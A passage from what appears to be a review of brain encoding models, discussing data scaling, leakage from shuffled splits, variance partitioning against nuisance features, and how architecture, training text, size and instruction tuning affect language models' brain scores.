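The final levels of 1.0 are extrapolated far beyond the data. It would be surprising if four noisy datasets all led to a perfect score, and the fit may not have allowed values above 1. The rise within the measured range is much better evidence.

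The project page *scaling brain models* (2026) ranks these gains above those from pretraining and fine-tuning. Growth was slowest on THINGS-EEG1, where $\alpha$ was about 0.05. Even there, the fitted curve implies that doubling the images would raise the score from 0.245 to about 0.27. For comparison, fine-tuning one vision transformer on brain data raised its average score from 0.529 to 0.535.

The same curve shows why scores from different papers are hard to compare. A laboratory with a quarter of the THINGS-EEG1 images would report about 0.19 for a network that scores 0.245 with all of them, and dividing by a correct noise ceiling would not remove the difference. A gap of 0.05 between two papers may therefore come entirely from the number of images each one used.

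The amount of data also depends on how often each subject saw each image, not only on the number of images. Subjects saw each training image once in THINGS-fMRI and four times in THINGS-EEG2, where the repeats reduce the noise in the fit. Story datasets vary even more. Cheng and colleagues fitted their fMRI models on about 20 hours of listening per person, while their ECoG recordings came from a single 30-minute podcast.

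Fitting every network on the same data removes this problem within a paper, but the ranking can still depend on the amount of data. Suppose one network scores 0.40 with 1,000 images and 0.50 with 10,000, while a wider one scores 0.35 and then 0.53. The wider network would rank lower in a small study but higher in a large one. Gokce and colleagues saw this kind of reversal between mappings on THINGS-fMRI, where the linear mapping was best with the fewest images but the attention mappings overtook it with more. A ranking at one amount of data therefore partly reflects how much data each network's features need to be fitted well.

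### What a paper has to report

To let others repeat a ranking, a paper should give:

- the exact version of each network, the layers tried, and the data and rule used to choose among them
- the treatment of image positions or word pieces, and the amount of context for each word
- the number of features before and after any reduction, the method of reduction, and the score of an untrained baseline
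- the delays or response curve for fMRI
- the scaling of the features, the range of penalties, how the researchers chose among them, and whether any choice fell at the edge of the range
- the number of stimuli and repetitions for fitting and for testing, the way the researchers separated the two sets, and scores at several amounts of fitting data
- the recording units included, with raw scores and noise ceilings as well as normalised scores

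## Can a score be high for the wrong reason?

Even when every network goes through the same protocol, a high score may have little to do with how the brain processes language or images. Information about the test data may have leaked into the training data. The network's features may also contain a simple property of the stimulus, such as sentence length, that predicts the recordings on its own.

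### Leakage between neighbouring moments

Brain responses close together in time resemble each other, which neuroscientists call temporal autocorrelation. Much of this resemblance is unrelated to the stimulus, because blood flow changes over several seconds, scanners drift, and alertness rises and falls over minutes.

A score can be high for the wrong reason when a researcher picks the test points at random from a continuous recording, which is called a shuffled split. Suppose a volunteer reads a passage of four sentences while drowsy, which lowers a voxel's response to all four. The third sentence goes into the test set and the others into the training set. The mapping can learn from the training sentences that this passage goes with low responses, and so predict a low response to the third. It only needs features that are similar within a passage and different between passages. Almost any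 language model has such features, because the sentences of a passage share a topic.

The gain can be large. If neighbouring responses correlate at 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, predicting each response as the average of its two neighbours gives a correlation of 0.63. This prediction uses no information about the stimulus. Noise ceilings don't protect against this, because they assume that the predictions are unrelated to the noise in the test data.

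### Blocks, gaps and filters

The remedy, which Maier and colleagues recommend, is to test on contiguous blocks, such as whole passages or stories, with gaps between them and the training data. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for encoding models, compared ways of splitting the data on two fMRI datasets of people listening to stories. Scores were highest with shuffled splits, lower with contiguous blocks, and lowest after trimming the edges of the blocks.

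The right gap depends on the recording. *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie* recommends 32 seconds for its recordings of single neurons, while *BrainWideBench* (2026) leaves 20 seconds in its recordings from mice. Longer blocks reduce leakage further, but the electrodes shift over a session, so predicting a distant block becomes harder for reasons unrelated to the model.

Filtering the whole recording before splitting it can undo the separation between training and test data. To remove slow drift, a high-pass filter in effect subtracts from each point an average of the points around it. If that average covers 50 seconds on either side and the gap between the two sets is 20 seconds, the last training point is computed partly from the first 30 seconds of test data. Researchers can avoid this by filtering the two sets separately or by leaving a gap longer than the filter's reach.

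Filtering the training and test data together does not always inflate accuracy measurably. *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance* (2024) filtered them together, then repeated some analyses with the two perfectly separated and found no difference in accuracy. That study concerned decoding, which predicts the stimulus or task from brain activity instead of the reverse. Filtering also does not replace a proper split, because it removes slow drift but can leave other autocorrelation behind. *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024) advises against relying on filtering alone.

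Leakage also doesn't always change a ranking much. In *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a decoding benchmark for optical recordings of blood oxygen, switching from shuffled to contiguous splits lowered models' average accuracy by 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points, and the only change in ranking was that the sixth and seventh models swapped places. The effect on accuracy can be much larger. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* cites earlier work in which leaving out one sample at a time overstated fMRI decoding accuracy by up to 43%.

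### What shuffling did to a language ranking

Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) used shuffled splits to rank language models. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the three datasets from that ranking, concentrating on GPT2-XL, the best model in it. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 45 models.

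The datasets are small. In Pereira2018, ten people read short passages in a scanner, which gave one fMRI response per sentence. The dataset has two experiments, with 96 and 72 passages. Fedorenko2016 contains ECoG recordings of five people reading 52 eight-word sentences. In Blank2014, five people listened to eight stories during fMRI.

To measure the leakage, the researchers built a control called the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM), which contains no language. For Pereira2018, they gave each sentence its own feature, equal to 1 for that sentence and 0 for all others. They then blurred these features within each passage, so neighbouring sentences have similar features and sentences from different passages share none. When whole passages are held out, OASM scores zero, because the features of the test passages are always 0 in the training data.

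With shuffled splits, OASM roughly matched or outscored GPT2-XL on all three datasets. On Blank2014, Feghhi and colleagues found that OASM explained 103.6 times as much variance as GPT2-XL. With contiguous splits, GPT2-XL's scores fell but stayed above OASM's, which were zero.

Changing the split also changed how layers and models compared with each other. On Pereira2018, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL had scored best, but the middle layers scored best with contiguous splits. Across layers, the correlation between scores from the two kinds of split was between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how Hadidi and colleagues combined the activations for each sentence.

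The 2021 study also found that models better at predicting the next word were better at predicting brain data. With contiguous splits, this correlation depended on including static word embeddings, which give each word the same list of numbers whatever its context and scored below the language models on all three datasets. Among the language models alone, the correlation was not significant on any dataset. Models that process text in one direction, like GPT-2, also no longer consistently beat those that use later words as well. Part of the one-directional models' earlier advantage on Pereira2018 came from using only the activations for a sentence's last token. With that method and contiguous splits, 51.1% of the comparisons significantly favoured one-directional models, against less than 10% when the researchers averaged or summed activations over tokens.

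Hadidi and colleagues identified seven later studies that used shuffled splits, including the one in which instruction-tuning raised brain scores by 6.2%. That gain may be real, but it needs retesting with contiguous splits. Shuffling was much rarer with other datasets, where they found it in only one of the 28 language studies they reviewed.

### Separating shared from unique prediction

GPT2-XL still predicted some brain activity after the researchers removed the leakage, and they asked how much of that prediction came from nuisance features. These are properties of the stimulus, such as the number of words in a sentence, that predict the recordings but are not what the researcher wants to study.

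Variance partitioning answers this by fitting three encoding models: one with the nuisance features ($N$), one with the network's features ($L$), and one with both. Their scores on held-out data give

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{unique to the network} &= R^2_{N+L} - R^2_N\\
\text{unique to the nuisance features} &= R^2_{N+L} - R^2_L\\
\text{shared} &= R^2_N + R^2_L - R^2_{N+L}
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the nuisance features explain 0.020 of the variance, the network 0.030, and both together 0.034. Then 0.014 is unique to the network, 0.004 is unique to the nuisance features, and 0.016 is shared. The nuisance features account for 0.016/0.030, or 53%, of what the network predicts. Both reanalyses report this percentage, averaged over participants:

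| Dataset | Simple features | Share of GPT2-XL's prediction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018, 96 passages | Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | Feghhi and colleagues |
| Pereira2018, 96 passages | The same, plus static word embeddings | 81% | Feghhi and colleagues |
| Pereira2018, 72 passages | Sentence length and position in the passage | 61% | Feghhi and colleagues |
| Pereira2018, 72 passages | The same, plus static word embeddings | 90% | Feghhi and colleagues |
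| Fedorenko2016 | Word position in the sentence | 82% | Feghhi and colleagues |
| Blank2014 | Position in the story and word rate | Nearly 100% | Hadidi and colleagues |

(Length and position also account for practically everything that an untrained GPT2-XL predicts on Pereira2018.)

The static embeddings in the table came from averaging another language model's activations, but GloVe, a simpler method, gave similar results. Adding features for word senses and syntax raised the shares on Pereira2018 to 90% and 98%. But the syntax features came from GPT2-XL's own activations, so adding them partly explains the network in terms of itself.

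Hadidi and colleagues found that the language model GPT2-XL kept a clear advantage only on Pereira2018. There, it scored significantly higher than a baseline of position, word rate and GloVe with two of the three ways of combining tokens, and adding it to the baseline significantly improved prediction for about 3.4% of voxels. Adding it to position alone improved prediction for about 4.7% of electrodes on Fedorenko2016 and for none of the 60 brain regions on Blank2014. Three other language models gave similar results.

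These datasets may understate what language models can add. GPT2-XL has 1,600 features per layer, and the larger Pereira2018 experiment has only 384 sentences, so the mapping may not have had enough data to use the features well. Hadidi and colleagues note that studies with longer stories and larger samples often find that models that are better at predicting the next word also predict brain data better. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) also found significant predictions of brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But word predictability did not reproduce the pattern of scores across layers, which counts against next-word prediction as the main explanation.

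### Limits of variance partitioning

The calculation assumes that each of the three scores reflects what its features can predict. A regression with thousands of features may overfit, so the combined model can score too low, which makes the network's unique share look too small. Both groups reduced this problem by giving each set of features its own ridge penalty and correcting for cases where adding features lowered the score.

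The percentage is also unstable when the network predicts almost nothing. If $R^2_L$ is 0.001, an error of 0.001 in the combined score changes the percentage by 100 points. The figure of nearly 100% for Blank2014 is therefore imprecise. The finding that GPT2-XL improved no region does not depend on that figure.

An error in the baseline can also raise a network's score. Suppose a voxel's response follows the logarithm of sentence length, but the baseline contains only the length. A network whose features include something close to the logarithm will then explain additional variance, and the researcher may mistake this for evidence of language processing. The variance that a network uniquely explains therefore depends on which nuisance features the researcher included in the regression, and in what form.

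### When the brain represents the nuisance feature

The shared part causes the most disagreement because the calculation does not show which features are responsible for it. A defender of language models can reply that the brain may represent word position or sentence length, in which case a network that predicts these signals has captured something real about the brain.

Fedorenko2016 supports this reply. In many of its electrodes, activity rises from word to word as the reader builds the meaning of the sentence. Word position predicts that rise, but so would a good model of how meaning accumulates. Removing everything that correlates with position would remove part of the process researchers want to explain. Hadidi and colleagues accept that the position signals in Fedorenko2016 and Pereira2018 could reflect linguistic content, a real representation of position, or both. Even OASM's predictions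 are probably partly linguistic, because neighbouring sentences have related meanings.

But this doesn't support the stronger claim that the brain works like GPT2-XL. If a count of the words read so far predicts an electrode's responses nearly as well as GPT2-XL does, those responses provide little evidence for next-word prediction or any other specific mechanism, because the shared variance is compatible with both explanations.

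A better experiment would separate word position from accumulated meaning, for example by comparing ordinary sentences with word lists of the same length. More regression on the same recordings won't separate them, because they rise and fall together in the stimuli. If activity rises equally in sentences and lists, position is the better explanation, but if it rises only in the sentences, accumulated meaning is.

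### Controls that keep the statistics but break the match

Another approach is to test the network against altered versions of its own features. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) required each network to beat both a nuisance baseline and the best of several "severe controls". One control shifted the activations in time, which preserves their autocorrelation but pairs them with the wrong brain responses. Others used random features of the same size or shuffled the token order.

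None of the 414 comparisons passed. Compared with the nuisance baseline alone, the network scored higher in 196 or 243 of them (the paper gives both counts). When Jia replaced the best control with the average of the best three, 25 passed.

This shows that beating a nuisance baseline is a much weaker result than beating strict controls, but it is poor evidence that language models in general fail to predict the brain. Only 35 of the 138 raw correlations were above zero, so most of the networks had no successful prediction for a control to explain away. All six networks were small, and 378 of the 414 comparisons came from one MEG dataset. After Jia combined the data, each dataset contributed only one independent unit, too few to estimate uncertainty.

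The test may also have missed weak signals. As a check, Jia predicted the MEG recordings from the loudness of the speech, which certainly affects the brain. The correlation was 0.027, only 0.003 above the best control. Some of the severe controls retained real language content. One cleared the network's context at the start of each sentence but kept the words and grammar within the sentence. Scoring below that control would not mean that a network's score came from a nuisance feature.

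### Backgrounds in the monkey data

Shuffled splits cause much less leakage when photographs appear in a new random order on every repetition, because each photograph's neighbours in time change. Vision scores can still depend on unintended features.

Malhotra and Bowers (2024) tested this in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, using one of Brain-Score's datasets for IT, the late visual area in macaques. Its 3,200 images show objects on random backgrounds, so a model should have to recognise the object to predict the response. They fitted the mapping as usual and tested it on 168 pairs of images. In the control condition, the network received the same image as the monkey. In the swap condition, it received the same object in the same pose on a different background.

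Swapping the background reduced the explained variance by more than half for all four networks tested. So a large part of the score depended on something other than the object, even though Brain-Score uses this dataset to measure how well networks model object recognition.

The networks could still be accurate models of IT. If the neurons respond to backgrounds, even a perfect model of them would do worse in the swap condition, because it would receive a background that the monkey never saw. It would help to measure how much the monkey's IT responses change when the background does. If they change very little, the networks are relying on features that IT largely ignores, but if they change as much as the predictions do, the networks should be using the background.

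### Testing on new kinds of stimuli

Researchers can expose a nuisance feature without knowing in advance what it is by fitting the mapping on one kind of stimulus and testing it on a different kind. The feature may predict responses to the first kind but not the second.

Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, compared 38 vision networks with recordings from area V4 in three macaques. They fitted the mappings from networks to recordings on images of objects against natural backgrounds. On new images of this kind, the networks scored from 0.68 to 0.84. On synthetic images of abstract patterns, the same mappings scored from 0.35 to 0.61.

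With ResNet50, one of the 38 networks, 85% of neurons had a correlation above 0.6 on the natural images, but only 38% did on the synthetic ones. The network may have the right features, but the natural images may have been too similar to one another to reveal the right weights. Ren and Bashivan therefore fitted the mapping on synthetic images. It predicted responses to other synthetic images fairly well but hardly transferred to natural ones. This suggests that each mapping found combinations of features that worked only for its own kind of image. Training on both kinds together would test more directly whether one set of weights can work for both.

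The new stimuli also widened the gap between the best and worst networks, from 0.16 to 0.26. Networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image mostly did better on the synthetic images than ordinary versions of the same networks. A network's accuracy at recognising objects, even in sketches or corrupted photographs, did not significantly predict its score on either kind of image. Encoding models with nearly the same score for a neuron sometimes made very different predictions for individual images.

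Harel, Paugam and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Brain Encoding*, found a similar drop with a much smaller change in the stimuli. Five people played *Super Mario Bros.* in an fMRI scanner for 84 hours in total. The researchers predicted the players' brain activity from a network trained to play the game, from the same network untrained, and from the contents of the game console's memory, using 3,872 features from each.

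On new attempts at 20 familiar levels, all three did well, explaining about 30% of the variance in the best-predicted brain areas. The trained network did slightly better than the untrained one, which did slightly better than the console's memory. On two levels left out of the fitting, all three scored far lower, and for most participants and models this drop was larger than any difference between the models. On familiar levels, then, the console's memory predicted brain activity almost as well as the trained network did, even though nobody thinks the brain is organised like a Nintendo console.

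## Is it the training text or the architecture that makes a language model score well?

Suppose two invented language models, Alder and Birch, are tested with the same encoding protocol on the same recordings, and Alder still scores higher. Its lead could come from its architecture, meaning the kinds of layers it has and how they connect, or from its much larger training text, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which.

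### One lead, two explanations

Let X and Y be two architectures. A researcher trains each of them on two corpora (collections of text) and measures four brain scores:

| | Corpus 1 | Corpus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture X | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Architecture Y | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Now suppose that only two of these networks were public, X trained on corpus 2 and Y trained on corpus 1. X's lead of 0.24 to 0.22 would not show that its architecture is better, because the full table lets us divide the lead between text and architecture in two ways. We can compare the architectures on corpus 1, where X scores 0.02 below Y, and then add the 0.04 that X gains from corpus 2. Or we can start with the 0.01 that Y gains from corpus 2 and add X's lead of 0.01 over Y on that corpus. Both sums correctly give 0.02, but X's architecture lowers the score in the first and raises it in the second.

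This happens because the effect of the architecture depends on the text, which statisticians call an interaction. Y scores higher than X on corpus 1 but lower on corpus 2. On average, the architectures differ by only 0.005 and the corpora by 0.025, but a researcher needs all four scores to calculate these differences.

### Ways to separate them

The most direct approach is to train every architecture from scratch on the same text. Differences in their scores then show how much the architecture matters for that text, and repeating the training on a second text shows whether the answer changes. Training is expensive, so researchers usually do this with small networks, and the results may not hold for large ones. They also have to decide how long to train each network and with what settings, and a choice that suits one architecture may not suit another.

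Researchers who can't afford to train large models can look for two public models that differ almost only in the factor of interest. A model and its instruction-tuned version make a good pair because they share an architecture and original training. Pairs from different companies are less closely matched, since companies rarely publish everything about their training data.

A third option is to score checkpoints, which are copies of a network that its developers saved during training. The architecture, size and corpus are the same at every checkpoint, so any change in the score comes from training. But many abilities improve at the same time, including grammar, factual recall and word prediction, so it is hard to say which improvement raised the score. Checkpoints of one network also don't show how another architecture would have scored.

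A researcher can collect dozens of public models and use regression to relate their scores to properties such as size, architecture and amount of training text. This only works if the properties vary separately. If every model of one architecture was trained on web pages and every model of the other on Wikipedia, regression can't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of text. Models from the same family also resemble each other, so ten versions of GPT-2 provide much less evidence than ten unrelated models.

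### Four architectures on the same text

In *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022), Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues trained their own networks. They objected that the models in the 2021 comparison by Schrimpf and colleagues differed in size, vocabulary and training data, and that its brain datasets were small. They used fMRI recordings of 51 people listening to a 15,435-word English audiobook of *The Little Prince* that lasts about 90 minutes.

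The four architectures were GloVe, an LSTM (long short-term memory network), GPT-2 and BERT. GloVe gives each word a fixed list of numbers. An LSTM reads one word at a time and updates a running memory. GPT-2 and BERT are transformers, which use attention to compute each word's activations from a weighted combination of other words in the text. GPT-2 uses only earlier words and learns to predict the next one, while BERT uses words on both sides and learns to fill in missing words. All four had the same vocabulary of 50,001 tokens and the same choice of training texts, taken from Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg books. The LSTM, GPT-2 and BERT had versions with one, two and four layers.

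Pasquiou and colleagues used the same encoding protocol for every network. They joined the activations of all layers, fitted ridge regression on seven of the nine scanning runs, chose the penalty on an eighth and tested on the ninth. Holding out whole runs prevents leakage between neighbouring moments. They then averaged the correlations over the quarter of voxels that responded most consistently across listeners.

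| Architecture | Untrained score | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.063 | 0.015 |
| LSTM | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| BERT | 0.056 | 0.044 |
| GPT-2 | 0.047 | 0.045 |

(The untrained scores of the last three are for four-layer networks and the gains are for two-layer ones, so the columns add up only roughly. Untrained GloVe is a random list of numbers for each word.)

Training raises the brain scores by 1.5 to 4.5 points on the scale Pasquiou and colleagues use, which multiplies correlations by 100. The size of the gain depends on the architecture. Before training, the LSTM predicts the brain data better than either transformer. The transformers gain more from the same text, and trained BERT overtakes the LSTM, mainly around the auditory cortex. Pasquiou and colleagues conclude that training makes transformers the best models, but this fits BERT better than GPT-2, since the LSTMs had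 a higher average brain score than the GPT-2 networks over all the versions they compared.

Extra layers also helped only after training. Trained networks with four layers scored higher than those with one, by 0.02 for GPT-2, 0.01 for BERT and 0.004 for the LSTM. The larger number of features in four layers doesn't explain this improvement, because among untrained networks the extra layers made no difference to the LSTM or BERT and lowered GPT-2's score by 0.006.

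The voxels that gained most from training were largely the same for all three networks. When Pasquiou and colleagues took the top 10% of voxels for each network, the three sets overlapped by 75%. These voxels overlapped by only 18% with the ones that untrained networks predicted best, so training also improved predictions where untrained networks did less well.

The study did not remove every difference between the networks. GloVe and the LSTM trained for 23 epochs (passes through the text), and GPT-2 and BERT for five. Pasquiou and colleagues checked how far the training had converged, but the number of passes might still account for some of the difference in scores. BERT and GPT-2 also differ in their training task and in which context words they can use, so BERT's higher scores throughout the brain's language network could come from either difference.

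The test of the training text is weaker than the test of architecture. Pasquiou and colleagues compared Wikipedia alone, at 425 megabytes, with Wikipedia plus Gutenberg books, at 4.8 gigabytes. The larger corpus gave better predictions, and they warn against using public models trained only on Wikipedia. But it was eleven times as large and consisted mostly of books, which are more like *The Little Prince* than an encyclopedia is, so the improvement could come from the amount of text or from its genre. They made this comparison only for GloVe and the LSTM, so it doesn't show how much the transformers depend on their training text.

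### What an untrained network's score means

An untrained baseline is supposed to show what a network can predict before it has learned anything. Pasquiou and colleagues suggest a simple explanation for its score. If "the" always gets the same random list of numbers, the mapping can learn the average brain response to "the" and reuse it whenever the word returns. An untrained transformer gives "the" different activations in different contexts, which makes this harder. That would explain why untrained GPT-2 did worse than a fixed random list of numbers for each word.

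AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *From Language to Cognition*. They built small untrained networks and predicted brain responses from the activations at the last token of the text. Networks that combined several words scored higher than networks that processed only the last one, even when they simply averaged the words. Within a single untrained transformer block, attention combined with word-position information gave the highest score.

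The two results may be compatible, because the encoding protocols differ. Pasquiou and colleagues entered features for every word and smoothed them over time to match the slow blood response, so their regression combined neighbouring words even if the network did not. When the regression gets only the last token's activations, the network has to combine the words. Those activations can then also reflect the number of words, which matters because Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length and position account for nearly everything an untrained GPT2-XL predicts on the Pereira2018 sentences.

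A model's starting weights also affect its score. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, Hosseini and colleagues compared two untrained versions of GPT-2 with the same architecture. One was initialized with the standard settings of a popular software library, and it predicted brain responses well above chance. The other had all its weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, and it scored about zero.

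They conclude that an untrained network's success is not evidence for its architecture alone. Developers choose starting weights that help a network learn efficiently, so those weights may already contain some useful structure. The second version is an unusual starting point, though, because it also gave small random values to the weights that rescale each layer's activations. Those weights normally start at 1. A fair untrained baseline would use the trained network's actual starting weights and repeat the test with several random draws.

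AlKhamissi and colleagues held out whole topics and still found that untrained networks scored about half as high as trained ones. So if a trained model has a raw score of 0.20, its untrained version might score about 0.10.

### One architecture, two languages

Training a model with billions of parameters is too expensive for most neuroscience laboratories, so Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, used a public pair. LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B both have 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and the same basic architecture. About 90% of LLaMA-2's training text was English, while an estimated 55% of Baichuan2's was Chinese. Guo and colleagues tested them on 49 English, 35 Chinese and 28 French listeners, who each heard *The Little Prince* in their own language. They also tested several multilingual models, including BLOOM-7B. The normalised scores were:

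| | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| BLOOM-7B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

LLaMA-2 scores far higher than Baichuan2 for English listeners and far lower for Chinese ones, even though the two architectures are nearly the same. A researcher with only English recordings might have blamed Baichuan2's lower score on its architecture.

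The recordings for each language came from a different institution (Cornell University, Jiangsu Normal University and the French centre NeuroSpin), so the scanners and volunteers differed too. This makes it risky to compare numbers across a row. Dividing by the noise ceiling helps only partly, particularly since Guo and colleagues estimated the ceiling from correlations between listeners, which can make it too low. The site cannot explain the reversal, however, because both models predict the same recordings within each column. A poor scanner could shrink one model's lead but should not reverse it. In raw correlations, LLaMA-2 leads by 0.064 for the English listeners and Baichuan2 leads by 0.081 for the Chinese ones.

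The two models are only approximately matched. LLaMA-2 splits the average Chinese word in the story into 3.8 tokens, and Baichuan2 splits it into 1.6. Guo and colleagues used the activations at each word's last token, so Baichuan2's advantage in Chinese may come partly from how it splits words. Word splitting can't explain its low English score, because the models split English words almost equally, into 1.3 and 1.4 tokens. The two companies' training texts probably also differed in quality and subject matter. The comparison therefore shows that some difference in how these two models were prepared matters a great deal, and the main training language is the most likely cause.

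Guo and colleagues also claim, with less support, that scores fall as the grammatical distance between the model's main language and the listener's grows. Three languages provide only three distances, and in English-dominant models these correlate at 0.89 with each language's share of the training text. They acknowledge that testing the claim requires at least ten languages. By their measure, Chinese is slightly closer to French (0.44) than to English (0.48), yet Baichuan2 scored lower for French listeners than for English ones, which counts against the claim. Their test of how well a mapping fitted on one language works on another is also hard to assess, because the paper gives two different figures for English to French, 73% and 62%.

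### How much text is enough?

Language models usually train on far more words than a person ever hears. Hosseini and colleagues tested whether they need that much text to score well. By one estimate, children hear 30 to 110 million words in their first ten years, so the researchers trained GPT-2 networks of the same size on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They compared each network's score on the Pereira2018 sentences with that of the fully trained public GPT-2.

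Scores rose with the amount of training text. The networks trained on 1 million and 10 million words scored significantly below the public model, but those trained on 100 million and 1 billion did not. With about ten readers, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the scores are equal, but a large remaining gap is unlikely because scores rose steadily and then levelled off. BERT-like networks needed more text, and after 100 million words they still scored below their fully trained version.

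The comparison with children applies only to the amount of different text. The 100-million-word network was trained on its corpus repeatedly until its predictions stopped improving, by which point it had processed about 1.9 billion tokens. That is more than ten passes through the equivalent of ten years of speech, which a child hears only once.

Hosseini and colleagues therefore also tested checkpoints of a GPT-2 network trained on a corpus of 9 billion tokens. Its score stopped improving after about 1 billion tokens, before the end of the first pass, and fell slightly between 10 billion and 105 billion. Both experiments used shuffled splits, so leakage may account for part of every score.

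AlKhamissi and colleagues avoided this by holding out whole topics or stories. They used five brain datasets and eight sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with 34 checkpoints over about 300 billion tokens. From each network they took 128 units that responded more strongly to sentences than to a control condition, so larger networks had no advantage in number of features.

The scores stayed at the untrained level for the first 128 million tokens, rose steeply, and peaked at around 2 to 8 billion tokens. They then levelled off or declined, and networks of very different sizes followed much the same curve. Training matters a lot, but for these recordings almost all of its effect comes in the first few per cent of training.

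These plateaus make Baichuan2's English score harder to explain. LLaMA-2 trained on about 2 trillion tokens. If Baichuan2's total was similar and only a tenth of it was English, it still trained on 200 billion tokens of English, 25 times as many as the Pythia networks had when their scores peaked. Yet it scored 0.59 for English listeners, below the 0.69 of mBERT, a multilingual model with 110 million parameters. A shortage of English is therefore unlikely to explain the score. The proportion of each language may matter more than the amount, or Baichuan2 may differ from LLaMA-2 in some way that the matched comparison doesn't control for. Testing another pair of models with the same contrast of languages would help to decide between these explanations.

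### What the network learns as its score rises

AlKhamissi and colleagues also asked which abilities improve along with the brain score. They distinguish formal competence, knowledge of the rules of a language, from functional competence, the use of language to reason about the world. They measured formal competence with two sets of grammar tests, in which a model should, for example, give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They measured functional competence with six sets of questions on world knowledge and everyday reasoning.

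Formal competence rose early and levelled off at around 4 billion tokens, much like the brain score, while functional competence rose later and was still growing at the end of training. A regression predicted the brain score significantly better from formal competence than from functional competence. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the brain's language network mainly represents the structure of language, and that learning this structure raises brain scores.

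The timing fits that conclusion but can't establish it, because anything else a network learns early, such as which words are common or tend to occur together, would follow a similar curve. The brain score also began to rise before the grammar scores did. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that this is because right-or-wrong tests miss gradual progress. That is plausible, but the brain score would also rise first if it reflected something simpler than grammar that the network learned earlier.

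*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) tracked the difference between how well a model predicts activity in the left and right halves of the brain, because language depends more on the left half in most people. An advantage for the left half appeared between 5 billion and 13 billion training tokens, just as the model began to write well-formed sentences. Scores on school mathematics, world knowledge and common sense did not change at the same point. Learning that improves predictions equally on both sides does not affect this difference, so the result is better evidence for a link with grammar than the total score is. However, the evidence is still only that two changes coincided during training.

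A researcher could test the link directly by training the same network on texts that keep the same words but lack some grammatical structure, then checking whether the score still rises.

### Size and instruction tuning

The Pythia results suggest that size matters little once every network supplies the same number of features. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*. They compared LLaMA models of 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters, using recordings of 50 people who read five science articles in a scanner while a camera tracked their eyes. They also tested Alpaca and Vicuna, two instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA, at 7 and 13 billion parameters.

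Larger models predicted both brain activity and eye movements better, but the tuned models did no better than the originals of the same size. Newer LLaMA models of 8 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results for Chinese listeners. In a commentary on the study, *Larger language models better align with the reading brain*, Nastase (2025) also reports a benefit from size but not from tuning.

Gao and colleagues' result about tuning comes from closely matched pairs, so neither architecture nor original training text can explain it. It conflicts with the average gain of 6.2% that Aw and colleagues found, also in matched pairs. Leakage may have affected Aw and colleagues' result, but the studies also measured different things. Aw and colleagues used the networks' activations, whereas Gao and colleagues used attention weights, which describe how heavily a network weights each earlier word when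 processing a given word. Instruction tuning could change what a network represents about a word without changing its attention weights much.

The effect of size is less certain. Each layer of LLaMA has 32 sets of attention weights, called heads, in the smallest model and 64 in the largest. Each head supplied one feature in the eye-movement regression, so the larger models had up to twice as many features. If the same was true of the fMRI regression, the benefit of size may come partly from having more features. This would reconcile the result with that of AlKhamissi and colleagues, who kept the number of features fixed.

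The gains also depended on an analysis step in which Gao and colleagues first removed patterns that all the models share, such as attention to the preceding word. Without this step, larger models still scored higher overall, but the 13-billion model did not significantly beat the 7-billion one in any brain area, nor did the 30-billion model significantly beat the 13-billion one. The experiment was also small, with 133 sentences for fitting and 15 for testing.

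### Does better word prediction bring a better score?

In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues found that language models' brain scores rose with their skill at predicting the next word, but not with their performance on other language tasks. They took this as evidence that the brain is also built to predict upcoming words. If they are right, the training text and the architecture matter mainly because they help a network predict.

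The usual measure of prediction is perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = 2^{H}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 P(x_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in a test text and $P(x_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to token $x_i$ before seeing it. A lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

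The 2021 result came from a mixed collection of models, so any other property that varied with perplexity could have produced the correlation. Among the language models alone, the correlation was also not significant when Hadidi and colleagues used contiguous splits. The controlled studies only partly agree. Hosseini and colleagues varied only the amount of training and found that lower perplexity went with higher brain scores up to a point, after which perplexity kept improving but the brain score did not. Pasquiou and colleagues found no steady relation. Within each architecture, more layers improved both measures, but longer training sometimes improved one without the other.

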